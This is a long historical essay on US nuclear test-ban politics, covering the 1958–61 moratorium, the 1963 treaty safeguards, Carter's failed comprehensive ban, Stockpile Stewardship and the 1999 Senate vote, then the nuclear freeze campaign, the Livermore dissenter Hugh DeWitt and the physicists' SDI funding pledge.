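The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 and did not resume for almost three years. During that time the doubts about detection were almost impossible to resolve, because that required underground explosions. Congress gave a research programme called Vela more than $51 million in its first two years, but its scientists had to rely on theory and the few measurements made before the halt. American instruments picked up hundreds of signals, some of which could have passed for secret tests. The US government did not ask the Soviet government about them, for fear of upsetting the negotiations.

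The negotiators came closest to stopping all tests in the spring of 1960. They agreed in outline to ban all except small underground tests, which a separate moratorium would cover. They still had to settle how long the moratorium would last and how many inspections each country would accept. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit that might have settled both points collapsed.

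The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, openly and with very large bombs. In 1958 Bethe's panel had cited an intelligence estimate that if the Soviets badly needed to test, they would probably denounce a moratorium rather than cheat on it, and the estimate was right. In a 1996 recorded interview called *A ban on testing*, Teller said that the Soviets had prepared their tests while American work slowed down, and had caught up as a result. They had certainly prepared, but the panel had expected them to catch up even if testing continued, so it is hard to know how much of its lead the United States lost because of the moratorium.

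After 1961 the argument narrowed to how many inspections a treaty should allow each year. American officials had started from 20, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union. John F. Kennedy's administration came down to between eight and ten, and Kennedy himself would have considered six or even five. Khrushchev offered two or three and would go no higher. By then Swedish scientists doubted that inspectors would find radioactive debris even if they were let in, and American scientists increasingly agreed. The two governments failed to reach a comprehensive test ban over a difference of perhaps three inspections a year.

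Teller and Latter were only partly to blame for this. Khrushchev hated the idea of foreign inspectors, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. Still, the two physicists' doubts were very useful to American opponents of a ban. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to accept an imperfect system that would discourage cheating. Conservative Republicans in the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds vote, demanded an airtight one. Several qualified physicists said that the Soviets could hide tests in salt caverns, and opponents could cite that possibility without having to prove that the Soviets would do it.

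### Pauling and the scientists outside

Most of these disputes were between people with security clearances. Bethe, Rabi, Teller and Brown disagreed bitterly, but all had worked on weapons or advised the government about them. Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology who had won a Nobel Prize for work on chemical bonds, did not have their access to secret information. In the spring of 1957 he wrote a petition for an international agreement to stop testing, and about 2,000 American scientists, many of them biologists, signed it within weeks.

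Pauling said that scientists who studied radiation essentially agreed on the size of its effects, and that tests were already harming living people and future generations. He needed no classified information to say this. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that atmospheric testing damaged health, although its own internal studies had raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that was getting into food. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

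Other outsiders worried that attention to the health effects of radiation would obscure political and strategic questions. A committee whose findings the Federation of American Scientists published gave this warning in 1957. It also favoured a ban on large tests, partly because foreign monitors could be sure of detecting only those.

Their worry proved well founded, because fallout could be dealt with separately. In May 1958 Strauss himself suggested to Dulles that the United States might announce that it would test only in ways that produced no fallout, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958). Eisenhower had Killian examine a partial ban in February 1959, according to the *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* by Goodpaster, the president's staff secretary. That April Eisenhower offered Khrushchev an immediate ban on tests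 in the lower atmosphere, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Eisenhower Calls for Quick Ban On Surface Nuclear Explosions*. Khrushchev refused such offers until the late spring of 1963, and the three governments then agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty within a few weeks. The treaty removed most of the fallout that Pauling had campaigned against and avoided the question of how to detect underground tests.

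### The Senate hearings of 1963

The treaty went to the Senate in August 1963, where two panels heard witnesses. The Foreign Relations Committee would recommend for or against approval, while the Armed Services Committee's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee concentrated on military risks.

Teller opposed the treaty at both sets of Senate hearings. Because it would allow underground tests, he no longer had to argue that they could be hidden. He argued instead that the United States needed to learn more about the effects of nuclear weapons, and could do so only by exploding them in the atmosphere. He also wanted tests of complete weapons and more work on missile defence.

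John Foster, then the director of Livermore, told the senators that the treaty seemed disadvantageous from "purely technical-military considerations", but he left open whether political benefits might outweigh the military disadvantages.

Bradbury supported the treaty and said most of his staff at Los Alamos did too. He admitted it carried risks, but thought a vigorous programme of underground tests would keep them small. Throughout the negotiations, his laboratory had generally been more open to a test ban than Livermore had.

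Harold Brown's testimony was the most awkward for the treaty's opponents. He had worked at Livermore from 1952 to 1961 and had directed it before Foster. He had also served on Bethe's panel and helped to calculate the Geneva network, so he knew the detection problem as well as anyone. Now in charge of research at the Defense Department, he spoke for the treaty against his former colleagues. Jacobson and Stein guess that the new job had changed him. Livermore scientists tended to say that cost did not matter when national defence was at stake, and a man who had to divide a research budget every day could not think like that. A simpler explanation is that he belonged to the administration that had negotiated the treaty.

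York, Livermore's first director, supported the treaty too, so three of the laboratory's former directors split two to one in favour. Bethe, Rabi and Pauling also supported it. Strauss did not formally oppose it, but his testimony was mostly negative. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, backed it on condition that the government adopt safeguards, including continued underground testing. General Thomas Power, who commanded the nation's nuclear bombers and missiles, told the subcommittee that the treaty was not in the country's interest.

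The two committees heard many of the same witnesses but came to different conclusions. The Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval by 16 votes to 1. The Preparedness Subcommittee made no recommendation, but found that the treaty would bring "serious, and perhaps formidable" military and technical disadvantages. Stuart Symington, a member of the subcommittee, signed its report but announced that he would vote for the treaty.

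On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. It needed 66 votes, so it would have failed if 15 supporters had voted against it. Kennedy had worried that it might fail and had lobbied senators himself. Eleven Democrats and eight Republicans voted against it, nearly all of them from the conservative South and West. Four of the 19 sat on the seven-member Preparedness Subcommittee, where they had listened to both Teller and the administration's scientists. Another member, Henry Jackson, voted for the treaty with misgivings.

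## What the weapons laboratories gained for accepting limits on testing

To get the Limited Test Ban Treaty through the Senate in 1963, President Kennedy promised that the United States would maintain strong weapons laboratories and keep testing underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for these promises, and later presidents made similar ones when they wanted further limits.

Promises like these offer concessions in exchange for consent. This can work when an opponent has the power to block a limit but also wants something that the limit's supporters can provide. The supporters don't have to convince the opponent that the limit is wise. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) makes this point about senators. Debating a test ban often changes no votes, because each side repeats its own case, but bargaining often changes some. A senator who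 finds the arguments evenly balanced, or who needs a way to defend a yes vote at home, may accept a promise of better laboratories in return, and a few such senators can decide whether the Senate approves a treaty.

The laboratories had no vote, but they had power because presidents, generals and senators all asked them whether the weapons would still work.

| Period | Limit | Laboratories' position | Concession | Result |
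|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Ban on all tests except underground ones | Los Alamos in favour, Livermore mostly against | Continued underground tests, support for the laboratories | Senate approved the treaty, 80 to 19 |
| 1977–1980 | Comprehensive test ban | Both directors against | Three-year term, stated intention to resume testing | No treaty |
| 1992–1996 | Moratorium, then a comprehensive ban | Opposed at first, then accepted on conditions | Stockpile Stewardship Program | Testing stopped, and the United States signed the treaty |
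| 1999 | Ratification of the comprehensive ban | Hopeful about stewardship, but no guarantees | Safeguards that would bind future presidents | Senate rejected the treaty, 48 to 51 |

### The four safeguards of 1963

The Joint Chiefs at first opposed a test ban treaty, arguing in April 1963 that the United States could stay ahead only by testing in every environment. Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' testimony against a treaty would have doomed it. In June the Chiefs rejected any comprehensive ban unless it permitted small tests and provided for inspections. Exempting underground tests removed much of this objection because, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) noted, such a treaty would not need on-site inspections. The exemption was therefore the largest concession the Chiefs received, though Khrushchev's refusal to admit more inspectors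 would probably have forced Kennedy to accept it anyway.

In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff conceded that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs and that the treaty would preserve that lead. They were willing to accept this for political gains, such as a deeper quarrel between the Soviet Union and China. They worried most that "euphoria" would spread through the West and weaken its military effort. Before reaching this view, they had consulted the Atomic Energy Commission and its laboratories, among others.

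They asked for four safeguards. The United States would carry out "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve its weapons. It would maintain modern laboratories with programmes interesting enough to attract and keep good scientists. It would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and it would get better at detecting foreign ones.

In a letter to the Senate's two party leaders on 10 September, Kennedy gave "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that included all four. The Congressional Research Service considers the letter instrumental in winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and with him the Senate. This is plausible, since 25 Republicans voted for the treaty, more than enough to have defeated it had they voted against it.

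The United States conducted a little over 300 nuclear tests before the treaty and about 700 between the treaty and 1992. The difference in yearly rates was smaller. American tests averaged about 23 a year from 1951 to 1958, reached nearly 100 in 1962, after the moratorium collapsed, and ran at about 45 a year for the rest of the 1960s. The safeguards do not account for all of the later testing, because without a treaty the laboratories would have tested anyway, and partly in the open air. But after 1963 a president who wanted to cut the programme would have had to break a public promise.

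In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, said that without underground tests the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. Both missiles carried several warheads that could hit separate targets, an arrangement known as MIRV. Opponents of testing agreed that the tests had made a difference. The June 1978 issue of the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Interest Report* argued that a complete test ban in 1963 would have sharply inhibited MIRV, because designers had to test warheads of new shapes and sizes.

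The promise to stay ready to resume atmospheric testing did not last as long. Underground methods had improved and readiness was expensive, so President Gerald Ford reduced it to a "basic capability" in 1976, and in 1993 Congress forbade spending anything on it. The safeguards for the laboratories and for underground tests survived. The Senate restated them in 1990, when it voted 98 to 0 to approve a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons.

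### Two hours with President Carter

Jimmy Carter wanted to end underground testing as well. Four days after taking office in January 1977, he called for an "instant and complete" halt to nuclear explosions. By the end of that year, American, Soviet and British negotiators had settled 90 to 95 per cent of a treaty of unlimited duration, according to *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard 2012), a Columbia University thesis that draws on more than 75 newly declassified documents.

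In the 1950s the argument had mostly been about whether the Soviets could cheat. It then shifted to whether American weapons would still work. Weapons corrode and otherwise deteriorate in storage. Inspectors take samples apart to look for faults, and the laboratories had sometimes exploded a weapon to check a repair. Carter had apparently not given this much thought. When the British prime minister, James Callaghan, raised it, Carter replied that the question "has not been brought to me", according to the official *Memorandum of Conversation*.

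On 2 May 1978 the Special Coordination Committee, a group of senior national security officials, discussed a British suggestion that the test ban treaty expire after a fixed period. General David Jones, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, opposed any ban and cited the laboratory directors, who had said that they could not maintain adequate confidence in the weapons without testing. Under questioning, he admitted that the directors had been talking about a permanent ban.

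Harold Brown, the former Livermore director who had testified for the 1963 treaty, was now secretary of defense. He favoured announcing publicly that the United States planned to resume testing when the ban expired, because this would help the laboratories keep their staff and would be better received in Congress. It would also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to extend the ban. The State Department feared that the announcement would undermine the ban's main purpose, which was to discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons.

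On 20 May Carter chose a five-year ban on all nuclear tests. James Schlesinger, the energy secretary, arranged for Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, to meet the president on 15 June. They met for almost two hours, and the directors objected to the ban. A few years later Agnew told Mulkin, in *The View from San Diego*, that he and Batzel had "turned Carter around". As evidence, he cited the many enemies they had made on the other side.

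Within weeks Carter had approved better terms for the laboratories, writing "ok" on a draft by Brzezinski (1978), his national security adviser. *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC* cut the treaty to three years and allowed scientists to continue explosive experiments with a force of less than a hundred pounds. Under its terms, Carter would tell the Senate that he intended to resume testing after the treaty ended unless a vigorous safeguards programme showed that testing was unnecessary.

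The laboratories' reply shows that they cared most about keeping their ability to design weapons. Schlesinger (1978) forwarded the directors' comments that July in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger*, and said three years was clearly preferable because it would delay "the loss of weapons design capability". He expected only limited harm to safety and reliability. He wrote that good designers would be hard to keep even for three years, so the government should give them tangible proof that testing would resume, along with the money to restart it.

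In April, Agnew had written to Congressman Jack Kemp, in a letter FAS quoted, that the most significant reason to continue testing was to maintain the ability to design and develop weapons. He also expected that, with ample money and materials and enough non-nuclear testing, the laboratories could maintain the existing stockpile for at least ten years, twice the length of the ban he went to the White House to oppose.

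### The letter from Bradbury, Garwin and Mark

On 15 August three scientists with long experience of Los Alamos wrote to Carter to contradict the directors. Norris Bradbury had run the laboratory for 25 years, and Carson Mark had led its theoretical division for 26. Richard Garwin, who drafted the letter, had been a consultant there since 1950. Hans Bethe later endorsed the letter, and the October issue of FAS's *Public Interest Report* printed the full text.

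The three distinguished maintaining the stockpile from improving it. They wrote that inspection and disassembly had found almost all the faults in stored weapons, and that hardly any had required a nuclear test to resolve. Engineers could rebuild a faulty part exactly, rebuild it with a small change that experienced people had reviewed, or replace the whole nuclear explosive with one that had already passed a test. One Polaris missile warhead had received a new nuclear system, although a different surface treatment on one component would have fixed the problem.

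They also answered the objection that safety rules might ban some of the old materials. The few workers who needed to handle them could wear plastic suits with their own air supply, which a nuclear weapons program could afford even if a lightbulb factory could not.

If designers kept making the weapons lighter or cheaper without tests, however, the results would become uncertain. The three scientists thought the United States should stop making such improvements.

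Donald Kerr, the Energy Department official in charge of weapons programmes, replied that people would not be so disciplined. "Given real life pressures and fallible human nature", he told FAS, they might put new designs or badly reasoned changes into the stockpile. This was a reasonable worry, but it was about managing the laboratories, not about the physics, which was hardly in dispute. Kerr soon became director of one of those laboratories, Los Alamos.

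The letter also made a concession. It said it would welcome an official statement, issued with the treaty, that the government would fully support inspection and remanufacture. The directors, however, wanted support for designing weapons rather than just maintaining them.

### Why the concessions of 1978 failed

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never completed their treaty. Agnew's account gives the two directors too much credit. Carter had already retreated from a permanent ban to a five-year one when they met him, so their meeting can explain at most the later cut to three years and any enthusiasm he lost for the treaty.

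Their earlier written opinions also mattered because the Joint Chiefs used them. Leonard concludes from the declassified papers that opposition inside the government caused Carter's changes, which prevented agreement in 1978 because the Soviets had to reconsider each new position. The historian Olav Njolstad, whose work he reviews, put more weight on the Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which would cap the two countries' missiles and bombers. Carter decided that summer to delay the test ban until the Senate had dealt with SALT.

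A later memorandum supports Njolstad. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance*, Vance and Warnke, the arms control director, told Carter that the Soviets were still moving towards American positions on all major issues. The two men nevertheless advised delaying a final round of talks until about the middle of 1979, partly to avoid complicating the vote on SALT. If the Soviets were still so willing to compromise after the term had shrunk to three years, the shorter term cannot have been fatal, and the delay probably did more damage.

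The bargain also failed at home. The Joint Chiefs said in May that no comprehensive ban was in the national interest, and a treaty with a promise to resume testing was a poor result for the people who had wanted to end testing. The laboratories had little reason to compromise, because they preferred to go on testing and could do so if the negotiations failed.

### The moratorium and Stockpile Stewardship

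The laboratories held this position through the 1980s. Physics Today (1983) quoted Batzel's view that the country could not assure the credibility of its deterrent for long without nuclear testing. Livermore's *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) made the case at length. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, disputed it in his own report.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Congress stopped the weapons laboratories from testing as they had before. An amendment to an energy spending bill halted American tests for nine months, allowed only a few after that, and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 2 October 1992. The last American test had taken place the month before.

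This time the laboratories got their concession after the limit was in place. President Bill Clinton extended the testing moratorium, and in 1993 Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain the weapons without exploding them. The law's stated purpose was to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, and it listed weapons design first among these. By the late 1990s the programme cost about $4.5 billion a year.

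Stewardship went well beyond the inspection and repair that Bradbury, Garwin and Mark had described. Scientists measure how the materials in an old weapon have changed, photograph mock implosions with powerful X-rays, and study matter at extreme temperatures and pressures using the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore. They put the results into computer simulations and check the simulations against records of past nuclear tests. They then compare the weapon's margin, meaning how far it is from failing, with the uncertainty in its performance. If the margin is comfortably larger, they judge that the weapon will work.

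The remaining technical question was whether to permit very small nuclear tests. In 1995 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government on classified matters, studied what tests of various sizes would add. The physicist Sidney Drell led the study, and experienced weapons designers from the laboratories took part. They concluded that, without testing, the country could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep, provided it maintained a strong stewardship programme, and that tests with the force of a few pounds of explosive would add little.

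On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty that permitted no nuclear yield. He said the laboratory directors had assured him that they could maintain the deterrent through stewardship. He also attached six safeguards, which the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* reproduces. The first two were the stewardship programme and modern laboratories. The last allowed a president to withdraw from the treaty if the government could no longer certify a weapon type critical to the deterrent. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996.

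Clinton offered the laboratories much more money than Carter had, but they were in a much weaker position. They had lost much of their purpose when the Cold War ended, and refusing to cooperate would not have brought regular testing back. Without tests or stewardship, a laboratory might have shrunk badly. The JASON study also helped Clinton because he no longer had to rely only on the laboratory directors' opinion.

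### The directors and the Senate in 1999

The treaty reached the Senate floor in October 1999. General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported it "with the safeguards package". Senate Democrats offered to write Clinton's six safeguards into the resolution of approval. Senator Joseph Biden explained that a condition of ratification would bind Clinton's successors, unlike a presidential promise.

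Three laboratory directors testified that month: John Browne of Los Alamos, Bruce Tarter of Livermore and Paul Robinson of Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. All three could certify the stockpile as it stood, but none would guarantee that stewardship could replace testing indefinitely. Tarter thought stewardship had an excellent chance of doing so if Congress supported it strongly and consistently. Browne's confidence also depended on sustained funding, and he worried about ageing weapons and the loss of experienced staff. Robinson, the most doubtful of the three, said that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty.

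Supporters of the treaty could quote the first half of each answer, and opponents could quote the second. The directors were probably being honest about an unfinished programme. But their caution also suited the laboratories, which needed Congress to keep funding them. A director who said stewardship had already succeeded would have weakened the case for the next year's budget.

On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting present. The treaty was 19 votes short of the 67 it needed, and only four Republicans voted for it. More enthusiastic laboratory directors might have won a few more votes, but they were very unlikely to have won 19. The safeguards had also lost most of their bargaining value, because the laboratories already had their programme and would keep it even if the treaty failed.

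### The laboratories' position since 2025

When the question of testing came up again in the autumn of 2025, Mark Schneider of the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington research institute, revived the laboratories' old argument. He wrote that American weapons were becoming less reliable and that the government should resume testing. He claimed that "vested interests" had developed at the laboratories in favour of stewardship, which he considered more expensive and less effective than testing.

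Livermore published a reply by George Miller in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that November (Miller, 2025). Miller, a former director of the laboratory, had been the lead author of its 1987 report on the need for testing. He now wrote that the three laboratory directors and the commander of the country's nuclear forces, in their independent yearly assessments, still found no technical requirement for a nuclear test. He also wrote that resuming tests would do more harm than good.

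He argued that tests had never proved the weapons reliable in the way people imagine. There were too few tests to draw statistical conclusions, and weapons were almost never exploded under the conditions of actual use. Experts had always relied on calculation and judgement, and their calculations are much better now because computers have become about ten million times more powerful in thirty years.

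Miller's change of mind might reflect the evidence, the laboratory's new interests, or both. Stewardship has paid for Livermore's largest machines, so Schneider's suspicion is fair. But JASON came to a similar conclusion in 1995, before most of those machines existed, so the technical case does not depend on Livermore's judgment alone.

By then the matter was urgent, because in late October 2025 President Donald Trump had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department does the testing, and that later statements by senior officials left it unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. Experts whom Losey (2025) consulted for *Experts* expected that if the United States resumed explosive tests, other countries would follow and use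 their own tests to catch up, much as Rabi had told Eisenhower in 1957.

In 2026 the government was still spending on alternatives to nuclear testing. That September the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that oversees the laboratories, approved the next stage in modernising a 50-year-old accelerator at Los Alamos that helps to sustain the stockpile (NNSA 2026). In the autumn the United States also blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a nuclear test muffled by decoupling, the method Albert Latter had worked out in the 1950s. According to Trevithick (2026), the purpose was to get better at detecting the kind of test that China is allegedly conducting in secret.

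### Whether the price was too high

The best argument for the concessions is that without them there would usually have been no limit at all. Kennedy could not have won a Senate vote against the Joint Chiefs, and the treaty they accepted ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere. Stewardship achieved more, sustaining a moratorium on testing for over thirty years without a ratified treaty. A president who wants to end the moratorium on technical grounds now has to overrule the laboratories, whereas in 1978 Carter would have had to overrule them to stop testing.

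The Congressional Research Service noted that some supporters of a comprehensive test ban see safeguards as a step in the wrong direction because they preserve weapons design. In June 1978 FAS predicted that if neither superpower could test, "weapons design will wither". Many supporters wanted a ban for that reason, and Agnew opposed it for the same reason. The 1963 safeguards protected design by keeping the tests, and the 1993 law did so by funding a substitute for testing.

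By this standard, the campaigners seem to have given up a lot in the 1963 bargain. It reduced fallout, which greatly benefited public health, but it barely affected the arms race and committed the government to improving its weapons. The campaigners had little chance of a better deal that year because the inspection talks were deadlocked. But they lost their main source of pressure, public alarm over fallout, and the next serious attempt at a complete ban came fourteen years later.

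Stewardship was a better trade, at least until recently, because for most of its history it refurbished old designs. Miller compares the results to a restored 1980s Chevrolet. But he adds that the laboratories are just beginning to consider weapons with new physical details, though these remain close to designs that past tests covered. NNSA is also trying to speed up production of plutonium pits, the cores that start a nuclear explosion. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) accuses the agency of cutting corners on safety and avoiding financial oversight to solve a problem that leading scientists do not think exists.

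New designs could eventually threaten the moratorium, which depends on the directors being able to say each year that they don't need a test. That gets harder the more a weapon differs from anything the laboratories have exploded. Bradbury, Garwin and Mark had recommended giving up such improvements for this reason, but no president has made that a condition of the laboratories' funding.

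## Dissenting scientists and united contractors during the nuclear freeze

The test ban talks of the Carter years ended without a treaty in 1980, just as activists were organising around a much larger demand, a nuclear freeze. Randall Forsberg, who directed a defence research institute in Boston, wrote the campaign's founding document, the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". While a test ban would mainly have hurt the laboratories, a freeze would also have stopped private contractors from building missiles, bombers and submarines, which gave far more of the industry a reason to object.

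### The freeze votes

In the spring of 1982, the Federation of American Scientists endorsed a freeze resolution sponsored by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield as the best one before Congress. Four votes over the next eighteen months show how far the campaign got.

| Date | Who voted | For the freeze | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House of Representatives | 202 | 204 |
| 2 November 1982 | California voters, on Proposition 12 | 3,871,345 | 3,528,463 |
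| 4 May 1983 | House of Representatives | 278 | 149 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | 40 | 58 |

In the first vote, the House replaced the freeze with a weaker resolution that President Ronald Reagan preferred. If one member had switched sides, a tie would have defeated the replacement. Democrats gained 26 seats that November, which largely explains the freeze's comfortable majority in May. Even then, members added a clause that would end the freeze if the two countries did not then agree on reductions. Later that month, the House voted to fund flight tests of the MX, a new missile with ten warheads.

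California's measure had no practical force either. According to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 12, Halting of Nuclear Weapon Production Imitative (1982)*, it required the governor to write to members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries proposing that both countries halt production. It passed with 52.3 per cent of the vote.

The campaign had many expert supporters by then. The official summary of the California measure, *Bilateral Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative* (1982), lists the Nobel laureate physicist Owen Chamberlain, a retired Air Force general, and a former assistant secretary of defense as signatories of the argument in favour. A retired admiral signed the argument against. Richard Garwin, the Los Alamos consultant who had drafted the 1978 letter to Carter, and a former head of science and technology at the CIA took part in hearings on the freeze, according to the Federation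 of American Scientists. Most of these people had left the weapons establishment or had never depended on it for a salary, so they could speak freely, but they could not say what the laboratories were telling the government that year.

### Contractors and business executives

No major weapons contractor seems to have endorsed the freeze. Senior executives from 30 member companies set the policies of the contractors' trade body, the Aerospace Industries Association. Its *1982 Annual Report* names Roy Anderson of Lockheed as chairman of the executive committee. Lockheed built the Navy's submarine-launched missiles, and a freeze would have halted that work.

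Contractors compete with each other, so a limit on one weapon can divide them. When Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, he relied on cruise missiles instead, so one company lost work and another gained it. A freeze would have stopped every nuclear programme at once, so no contractor could expect to gain work that another had lost.

Still, most of the evidence for the contractors' unity is their silence, and they had little need to speak because the Defense Department, their customer, was campaigning against the freeze. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, a television programme broadcast before the 1982 elections, described a 25-minute film featuring Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that opponents of the freeze planned to show in 40 states. Freeze supporters had made a commercial attacking the House Republican leader, Bob Michel, but no station in six of their target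 areas had agreed to sell them airtime.

Dissenting employees of contractors tended to quit before speaking out. Robert Bowman ran missile-defence research for the Air Force, then took a job in the aerospace industry. He left that job too, and in 1982 founded an institute that lobbied against space weapons. He told Science for the People, for its 1988 special issue *Science and the Military*, that he had less freedom of speech in industry than in the military. The magazine was openly antiwar, and its interviews give the dissenters' side.

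The freeze had business supporters. Harold Willens, a Los Angeles businessman, led the California campaign. In September 1982 Stanley Weiss, who had made his money in mining, launched Business Executives for National Security because he thought American business should do its part to address the arms race. Both men mostly spoke from outside the weapons business, so their support did not amount to an industry split. They could raise money and make the freeze look respectable to other executives, which was useful in a statewide campaign. But a legislator with a missile plant in the district could not learn from them whether the plant's owner could accept a freeze, and the plant's workers had no reason to feel their jobs were safer.

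### Hugh DeWitt at Livermore

The laboratories' managers opposed even the testing part of the freeze. General William Hoover, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programme, was unusually frank about why when he told a friendly House subcommittee that the weapons establishment was a government-owned corporation with about 35,000 employees. He asked the subcommittee's members to think of themselves as its board of directors. His investment strategy called for about 15 per cent more people in research and development, and for more underground tests.

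Hugh DeWitt, a theoretical physicist at Livermore, quoted this testimony in Physics Today in August 1983. DeWitt thought the laboratories were lobbying for their own survival, although they claimed only to carry out policy and give officials the scientific facts. By then Livermore had more than 7,000 employees and was asking for $584 million for the next year.

DeWitt also disputed a report by a newspaper columnist with access to secret briefing papers that the Soviet Union was cheating on the 150-kiloton limit for underground tests. He cited a letter from Michael May, a senior Livermore colleague, who said that classified documents reported no evidence of cheating. DeWitt wrote that the story came from Washington and that people in the laboratories didn't believe it.

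DeWitt's argument about reliability was more original. The laboratories said they could not be sure of rebuilding their warheads correctly without tests. He replied that they had chosen delicate designs because they had never seriously expected testing to stop, although a complete ban had been official American policy for twenty years. He thought clever designers could quickly produce sturdier warheads if told to. This was partly a guess, since his own research was on dense plasmas, and secrecy rules prevented him from discussing the designs in public.

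DeWitt was valuable to the campaign because he worked at Livermore. The lab's managers impressed Congress with technical language that few members could follow, which was harder to do when another Livermore physicist contradicted them. But he spoke only for himself, and his expertise covered only one part of the freeze. He had no special authority on whether the country needed more missiles or how inspectors might monitor a factory.

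His trouble with the laboratory had begun in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. DeWitt gave the magazine an affidavit showing that the information came from public sources, including an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller. The government failed to stop publication, and DeWitt received a letter of reprimand. Officials accused him of mishandling secrets, and he risked losing his security clearance and going to prison. Scientists and members of Congress protested, and after about a year the government dropped the charges. He concluded that publicity was his best protection and began accepting all kinds of invitations to write and speak.

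Livermore withheld from DeWitt the pay rises normal for someone with his experience. By early 1988 it was also giving him poor performance ratings, and two in a row could lead to dismissal. Managers said his work was irrelevant to the laboratory's programmes, which Science for the People called a thin disguise for punishing his politics. DeWitt expected to be out within months, but he stayed until he retired in 1996. He said a few colleagues shared his views but kept quiet because they feared for their promotions. *Hugh Edgar DeWitt*, an obituary by Gould and four others (2014), says he "paid a heavy price" at Livermore.

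DeWitt had been speaking out since 1979, early enough that he could have influenced the House votes, but his Physics Today article appeared three months after the second vote. The House was almost evenly divided in August 1982, so nearly anything might have tipped that vote, and it is hard to credit him or anyone else in particular.

### The pledge against missile-defence money

In March 1983, six weeks before the House passed the freeze, Reagan asked scientists to develop a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics called the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Star Wars. It provoked a far larger protest among scientists than testing had, but the protest did not start until the summer of 1985.

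Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois, asked colleagues to sign a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", which Physics Today printed that July. By the end of September, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, Physics Today reported. In all, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. By early 1988 the pledge had more than 7,000 signers in the United States and more than 12,000 worldwide. The American signers included 57 per cent of the faculty in the 20 highest-rated physics departments.

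The number of signatories solved the problem of conflicting scientific advice, which had troubled Eisenhower and the senators of 1963. Vera Kistiakowsky, who circulated the pledge in the physics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), observed that Congress could always find five eminent scientists on each side of a technical dispute. It was much harder to ignore 7,000 people refusing money when a rival committee in favour of SDI had signed up only about 90. One of the 90 was Harold Agnew, the former Los Alamos director who had lobbied Carter against a test ban.

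But signatures on a pledge don't measure opinion very well. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists. The physicists called the programme a step in the wrong direction by 54 per cent to 29, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21.

The pledge also didn't cut off the supply of researchers. SDI money for universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133.4 million in 1986, and was still $101.3 million in 1987, after adjusting for inflation. The programme needed engineers more than physicists, and engineers were less likely to refuse. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell, where the pledge had begun, estimated that a fifth to a quarter of faculty members had some interest in SDI contracts. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that J. R. Shealy, a Cornell engineer, used SDI money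 to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

The political effect is harder to judge. An SDI spokesman said in October 1987 that there had been "absolutely no impact". SDI's director, General James Abrahamson, had admitted a year earlier that the signature campaign was having a lot of impact and that he was disappointed. Congress was then trying to cut $2 billion from a $5.7 billion request. Other groups of scientists had published damaging studies by then, and a congressional aide could not separate the boycott's effect from theirs. Kistiakowsky thought scientists had stopped the budget from growing but had failed to reduce it.

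Most signers risked little, because they were promising to refuse money they had never received. Signing still carried some risk. In 1985 Donald Hicks, a Pentagon official awaiting confirmation, told senators he was not much interested in funding researchers who spoke out against the department's aims.

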